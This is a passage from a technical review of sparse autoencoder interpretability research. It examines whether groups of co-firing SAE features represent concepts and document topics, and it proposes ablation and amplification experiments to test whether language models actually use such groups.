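### Feature sets that change when one word is added

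Bolik and colleagues tested how stable a set of active features is. If features represent separate properties, the set that "yellow shovel" activates should be close to the union of the sets that "yellow" and "shovel" activate separately.

They began with artificial activations built from known directions that were nearly at right angles to each other. For pairs of directions, they compared the SAE features active for the combination with those active for either direction alone. In the basic experiment, which used up to 100 directions in a 50-dimensional space, the overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1. In larger experiments with up to 5,000 directions, the overlap was low for very narrow SAEs but high for sufficiently wide ones. When they took the directions from a real Gemma SAE, the overlap was lowest at intermediate widths.

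However, each direction appeared independently of the others in the training data for these SAEs. The experiment shows that SAEs can combine unrelated properties cleanly, but it doesn't test groups of correlated properties, which would be the relevant case for topics.

The sets were much less stable in real text. The team put 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five adjectives before each noun. Adding adjectives typically turned off between 20 and 60 per cent of the features that had been active on the noun without them. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and losses were greater in deeper layers, where a single adjective turned off about half the features.

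The noun was the same each time, so features that only detected the word would have stayed active. That some features disappeared counts against the simplest version of the word-statistics objection, especially in deeper layers. But it also makes it harder to treat a fixed set of active features as the representation of a concept. If each of four features had an independent 40 per cent chance of disappearing, all four would remain active only 13 per cent of the time.

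Bolik and colleagues considered two ways the SAE might cause the losses. The first was interference. SAE directions overlap, so new content can push an existing feature below its threshold. They simulated this by adding up to 2,000 random SAE directions to the activation, which produced losses of a similar size in some layers but did not reproduce the increase in deeper layers. The second was absorption, in which a feature for the specific phrase replaces the one for the noun. The losses were similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries of different sizes to reduce absorption, so absorption probably isn't the main cause either.

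The language model itself may represent the noun differently after an adjective. In the main model, about 60 per cent of the features lost in middle layers had been active in earlier layers, usually on the noun, so some of the information may already have been used or moved elsewhere. Most of the lost features were weakly activated at the noun rather than strongly suppressed. The experiment also needs a comparison with a neutral change, such as replacing "a" with "the" or moving the noun one token later, because some features may disappear after any change to the preceding text.

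Missed firings should matter less when co-occurrence is counted over whole documents. If an injury feature has a 50 per cent chance of firing independently on each of five relevant words, it will fire at least once in 97 per cent of articles. The feature would still be missing if something about the whole article, such as its style, suppressed it on all five words.

The same study compared feature sets with human categories such as birds. The team clustered words by the overlap between their active features, and separately by the similarity of their full activations. They then used adjusted mutual information to measure how well each clustering agreed with the human categories. The table shows results for the best layer of each model and, where there were several SAEs, the best SAE.

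| Model | Full activations | Best SAE feature sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Choosing the best of six SAEs for each Gemma model favours the feature sets, but they do only slightly better in two of the three Gemma models. In GPT-2 Small and Llama, they do clearly worse. The activations contain information about categories, but describing the activations as sets of active features doesn't make that information easier to recover.

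### Features that belong together but exclude each other

Clustering features by co-firing can also fail to group those that represent different parts of the same concept. In their study of manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues show that whether such features co-fire can depend on a single SAE setting, the number of features that can fire at once. They trained SAEs with different values of this setting on artificial activations generated from 48 known shapes, such as circles and spheres, with four present at a time.

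When few features could fire, the SAEs broke each shape into pieces. At an intermediate setting, a small fixed group of features fired together across the whole shape. When many could fire, the SAEs used a larger, partly redundant group whose members changed from point to point. A researcher who clustered features by co-firing could therefore reach three different conclusions about the same data.

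Groups of features may still be more reliable than individual features. When the team compared different SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the individual feature directions matched poorly, but the feature activations on inputs from one known concept matched closely. This suggests that the SAEs preserve the same structure in different ways. The comparison doesn't show that clustering would find the same group in each SAE, because the team had selected inputs from the concept beforehand.

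To find groups without labels, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if feature $i$ fires and $-1$ if it doesn't. The logarithm of the probability of a pattern of firings is then

$$\log P(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i\,s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i\,s_j$$

The constant makes the probabilities of all patterns add up to 1, and the numbers $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires overall. The couplings $J_{ij}$ account for any link that remains between two features once the states of all the others are known, and are zero if no link remains. The team fitted $h_i$ and $J_{ij}$ to the observed firings and grouped features with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.

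Couplings can show that two features exclude each other even when phi is close to zero. If a football feature and a tennis feature each fire in 10 per cent of windows and never together, phi is only −0.11, but the coupling is strongly negative. Grouping features by the absolute value of the coupling can therefore put these two in one cluster, whereas grouping by positive phi would keep them apart.

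In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperatures, Ising couplings clearly separated the three groups, as did the probability that one feature fires when another does. Similarity of direction and the correlation between activation strengths did not separate them. On a full SAE, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable", because many features respond to a mixture of things.

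The method also removes indirect correlations, which seriously complicates tests of topics. Bhalla and colleagues point out that two features may be correlated only because a third feature, or a hidden variable such as topic, influences both. The score and injury features in the imagined sports article are related in this way. Across all articles, the odds that the injury feature fires are 3.8 times as high when the score feature fires as when it doesn't. This ratio drops to 1.04 if the other features already make it 99 per cent certain that the article is about sport, and to 1.30 if they make it 99 per cent certain that the article is about something else.

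If the dictionary has many sport features, the couplings between them could therefore be close to zero, even if they all fire mainly in sports articles. A weak coupling doesn't refute the statistical claim that groups of co-firing features match topics, since it may only mean that the topic explains the co-firing. A strong positive coupling would suggest a more specific connection, such as a phrase that activates both features. But the Ising model can account for a hidden topic only as far as other features indicate it. If the SAE has few features related to that topic, an indirect correlation can still look like a direct one.

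Researchers should therefore calculate both phi and the Ising couplings for the same features. We would expect high phi with weak couplings if the features share a topic as a common cause. Strong negative couplings may mean that features divide a topic between them, but they could also occur between features for unrelated topics, such as tennis and tax law, that rarely appear in the same text. Researchers could distinguish these cases by checking on new documents whether the features that exclude each other predict the same broad label.

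## Does the model use groups of co-firing features?

The model probably uses groups of co-firing features to represent countries and simple relations such as "capital city". When researchers change such a group, the model's answer changes predictably. I have found no similar experiment on document topics.

### Why a match with labels can't show use

A classifier can read a topic from a model's features even if the model doesn't use them. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), a rule that adds up feature values recognised topics with an F1 score, averaged over the topics, of 94.3 to 96.2 per cent. It needed only 1,500 of the 163,840 features across ten layers of Gemma 3 1B. The score would be the same whether Gemma's later layers used those features to predict the next word or ignored them.

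*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) examines groups of an activation's own dimensions, identified by their signs, rather than groups of SAE features. These groups detected concepts with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.95, but subtracting a group from the activation changed very little.

A feature's average activity can also mislead. For small changes, removing a feature alters an output by roughly the feature's value $a$ times the output's sensitivity to it, $g$. Averaged over many texts, the effect is

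$$\overline{a\,g} = \bar{a}\,\bar{g} + \text{cov}(a, g)$$

Suppose a feature is 1 in half the texts, where the output's sensitivity to it is 0, and 0 in the other half, where the sensitivity is 2. The first term, the mean value times the mean sensitivity, is 0.5, but the covariance is −0.5, so removing the feature has no effect on average. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses a similar decomposition and reports that, when features were set to zero, the covariance was larger than the other term in a substantial share of the selected cases.

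### Removing and amplifying a group

To test for use, a researcher changes the group while the model processes a text and then runs the remaining layers. With $G$ for the group and $v_i$ for the new value of feature $i$, the altered activation is

$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in G}\,(v_i - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

Setting every $v_i$ to zero removes the group, which is called ablation. Raising the values above their current level amplifies it. Researchers can also activate features that were inactive. In the toy example with the activation (1.3, 1.5), feature 3 had a value of 1.98 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing feature 3 leaves (0.11, −0.08), and doubling its value gives (2.49, 3.08).

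Removing a group of features shows whether the model's predictions on a particular text depend on it, while amplifying the group shows whether it can push predictions in a certain direction, which is an easier condition to meet. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that boosting a few key features can change a model's behaviour even if many features represent the concept. Setting features to zero eliminates the concept's influence only if the researcher has found all the features that represent it.

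Either intervention can also damage the model generally. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) therefore divides the change in the intended target by the average change in everything else. If removing a sport group raised the model's loss by 0.20 on sports articles and by 0.02 on other articles, the ratio would be 10. If the loss on other articles rose by 0.18 instead, the ratio would be 1.1, and the effect would be hard to distinguish from general damage.

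### Countries, words and relations

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., preprint June 2025, published at ACL 2026) reports the most relevant interventions. Deng and colleagues ran a handful of prompts through language models, recorded which SAE features activated together, and grouped features into components based on these coactivations.

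Each prompt combined a concept, which was a country or a word, with a relation, such as a country's capital or the language of a translation. In a question about the capital of France, France is the concept and "capital of" is the relation.

Removing a component changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one produced answers that would be correct for a different question. For example, amplifying a component for Japan during the question about France should produce "Tokyo". Deng and colleagues also combined the two kinds of component. Amplifying Japan together with a "currency" relation should produce "yen", even though the prompt mentions neither Japan nor currency.

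The combined result is the most persuasive because general damage to the model might stop it from answering "Paris" but would be unlikely to produce the correct answer to a different question. The result suggests that one component controls which country the answer is about and the other controls what the model outputs about that country.

Most concept components appeared from the first layer, while the more abstract relation components were concentrated in later layers. An earlier version of the paper, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, covered only countries. It reported that within relation components, features in later layers tended to affect the output more strongly. This claim does not appear in the newer abstract.

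Deng and colleagues report that components captured concepts and relations more comprehensively than individual features did, without becoming less specific. This favours groups over single features, but it has two possible explanations. A component could contain several features with different meanings that jointly represent France. It could also contain nearly the same "France" feature from successive layers, because the residual stream carries information forward. Removing the feature from one layer might then do little, since the next layer has other routes to the same information, while removing it from all of the component's layers would work. The co-firing hypothesis about topics depends on the first explanation. Restricting each component to a single layer and comparing it again with its best single feature could distinguish the two.

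### How far this bears on topics

A country in a short prompt is much narrower than the theme of an article. The prompt contains the country's name, so features for it can fire at one token from the first layer onwards. A sports article may never contain the word "sport", and attention can combine the features scattered across its text only in later layers. In this respect, a topic may be more like a relation than a country.

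The output also differs. A question about a capital has one correct answer, so a researcher can count how often the model answers correctly, whereas an article's topic has a small effect on hundreds of predictions, for instance by making "coach" slightly more likely than "minister".

RAVEL, one of the tests that Karvonen and colleagues include, checks whether an intervention can change one attribute without changing others. For example, it copies feature values from Tokyo to Paris and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. A topic version would check whether an intervention can change an article's subject without changing its style.

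Some other experiments involve feature groups for subjects, though none of them chose the groups by co-firing. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced targeted probe perturbation. For each category of text, a researcher trains a classifier on the model's activations, finds the features most relevant to that category, sets them to zero and tests all the classifiers again. The score is

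$$\text{TPP} = \text{drop in the target's accuracy} - \text{mean drop in the others' accuracy}$$

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the test with reviews of books, electronics and home supplies. Removing the book features lowers the electronics classifier's accuracy from 75 to 70 per cent and the home supplies classifier's from 80 to 79. If the book classifier's accuracy fell from 85 to 60 per cent, the score would be that 25-point drop minus the other two classifiers' average drop of 3, or 22 points. However, the test uses stored activations and doesn't run the rest of the model, so it can show where the topic information is but not whether the model uses it.

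Karvonen and colleagues' unlearning test intervenes on a group of features for a subject while the model runs. They select features that fire more often on biology texts than on Wikipedia text, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. The test succeeds if accuracy drops a lot on biology questions and only a little on other subjects. But the selected features don't have to co-fire, and setting them to negative values changes the activation more than removing them would. A model could also lose facts about viruses and still recognise that a text is about biology.

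Among steering experiments, those by Zheng and colleagues come closest to the topics of documents. In one test, they removed a topic's direction and compared three to ten documents on that topic with an equal number on other topics. Their printed formula doesn't subtract the difference between the two groups that exists without any intervention, so some of the apparent effect of removal might reflect on-topic documents that were longer or harder to predict from the start.

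No study was found that removes a cluster of co-firing features matching a document topic and measures the effect on the model's predictions.

### An experiment on topics

The experiment could start with clusters built without labels. The researcher would use one set of labelled articles to pick the cluster that best matches each topic, then carry out the interventions on another set.

The natural outcome is next-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Let $\Delta(G,T)$ be the average increase in this loss on articles about topic $T$ when the researcher removes group $G$. With $m$ topics, the part specific to $T$ is

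$$S(G,T) = \Delta(G,T) - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{T' \neq T}\Delta(G,T')$$

$S$ has the same form as targeted probe perturbation but measures the effect on the model's own predictions. For example, if removing the sport cluster raises the loss by 0.040 on sports articles, 0.010 on education and 0.014 on science, $S$ is 0.028. If the increase has a standard deviation of 0.05 across sports articles, the average over 500 of them has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.004.

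For comparison, the researcher should repeat the removal with the best single feature for the topic and with random groups of the same size, firing frequency and typical activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used such random groups, with 20 trials each, to study how models infer a task from examples in the prompt. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, and by more than removing the random groups did. Because the researchers had selected the features for the task, this result supports the use of feature sets in general but provides little evidence about co-firing.

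Random groups of features are too weak a control for topics, because removing sport features will hurt the model's performance most on sports articles even if each feature works independently. As in the classifier tests, a better control is a group of equally topical features that don't tend to co-fire.

Removing a cluster could also do more damage simply because it changes the activation more. Li and colleagues found that co-firing features tend to have similar directions, and removing features with similar directions moves the activation further. Suppose four features each have a value of 2 on the same token. If their directions are at right angles, removing them moves the activation by a distance of 4. If each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the distance is 6.3. In a study of features for letters, *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) dealt with this by scaling its control interventions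 to the same distance on each prompt.

**Joint and separate effects.** If the model uses the features as a set, one might expect removing all of them to do more damage than the separate removals add up to. That is only one of the possibilities. Suppose removing all four features always raises the loss by 0.04:

| How the model uses the features | Removing one | Sum of four separate removals | Removing all four |
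|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes separately | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Any one of them is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| All four are necessary | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

If every feature in a set is necessary, removing them all together does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. So if the model uses co-firing features as a group, the joint damage should differ from that sum in either direction, and by more than it does for equally topical features that don't co-fire.

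To test whether a model uses a group of co-firing sports features as context, one could remove the group from the first 256 tokens of an article and measure the loss only on the next 256. An intervention at layer 12 can reach those later tokens only through attention in subsequent layers. If features only help to predict words next to those they respond to, removing an injury feature might affect the word after "hamstring" but not a sentence about the coach two paragraphs later. If the loss on the later tokens rises, mainly on sports articles, the model must be using the removed features as context.

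Amplification would complement this, for example with the ambiguous sentence "The club has until Friday to decide". If amplifying the sport group made football continuations more likely, but amplifying each member separately by the same total distance did not, the group would have an effect of its own.

### What could go wrong

Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction already changes the model's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues measure the damage with the loss recovered score:

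$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss when the whole activation is set to zero. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is 2.5, $H^*$ is 2.6 and $H_0$ is 12.5, the score is 99 per cent, even though the reconstruction adds 0.1 to the loss, more than twice as much as removing the sport cluster does in the example.

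One remedy is to measure every effect relative to a run in which the SAE reconstructs the activation with no features removed. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used this baseline for an image model. The formula for $x'$ avoids the problem because it changes only the selected features and leaves the SAE's error unchanged.

But the model could still use any topic information in that error. So if removing the cluster has no effect, the researcher should also remove the directions that a classifier uses to recognise the topic in the full activation. If this raises the loss on the topic, the model depends on information that the cluster does not capture.

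Strong amplification has side effects. In Zheng and colleagues' steering experiments, it made the text less natural. Limiting each feature to values it reaches in ordinary articles would reduce these side effects. Setting features to zero can also create unusual activations, so the test is worth repeating with each feature set to its average value.

Finally, other parts of the model may compensate for a removal. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) treats a strong recovery after a removal as a sign that other features have compensated. It also reports that removals in early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total downstream disruption as removals in late layers, so a cluster and its comparison groups have to come from the same layer. The researcher could check for compensation by also removing related features in later layers, but this would make it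 harder to tell which group the model had been using.

### Results that would confirm or refute the causal claim

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Removing the cluster harms its own topic more than removing any comparison group does, the harm extends to later text, and the separate effects don't simply add up | The causal claim gains strong support |
| The harm stays close to the words that activate each feature, and the separate effects add up | The features work one by one, which counts against the claim |
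| The best single feature does as much harm as the cluster | One feature is enough for this topic |
| Equally topical features that don't co-fire have the same joint effects | The model uses topic features, but their co-firing adds nothing |
| Removing the cluster does nothing, but removing the classifier's directions harms the topic | The SAE or the clustering missed what the model uses, so the claim remains open |
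| Neither removal has any effect | The model may not use the topic at this layer, or it may compensate |

The result would be stronger evidence if it held for several SAEs trained on the same layer, but it would still apply only to the topics tested.
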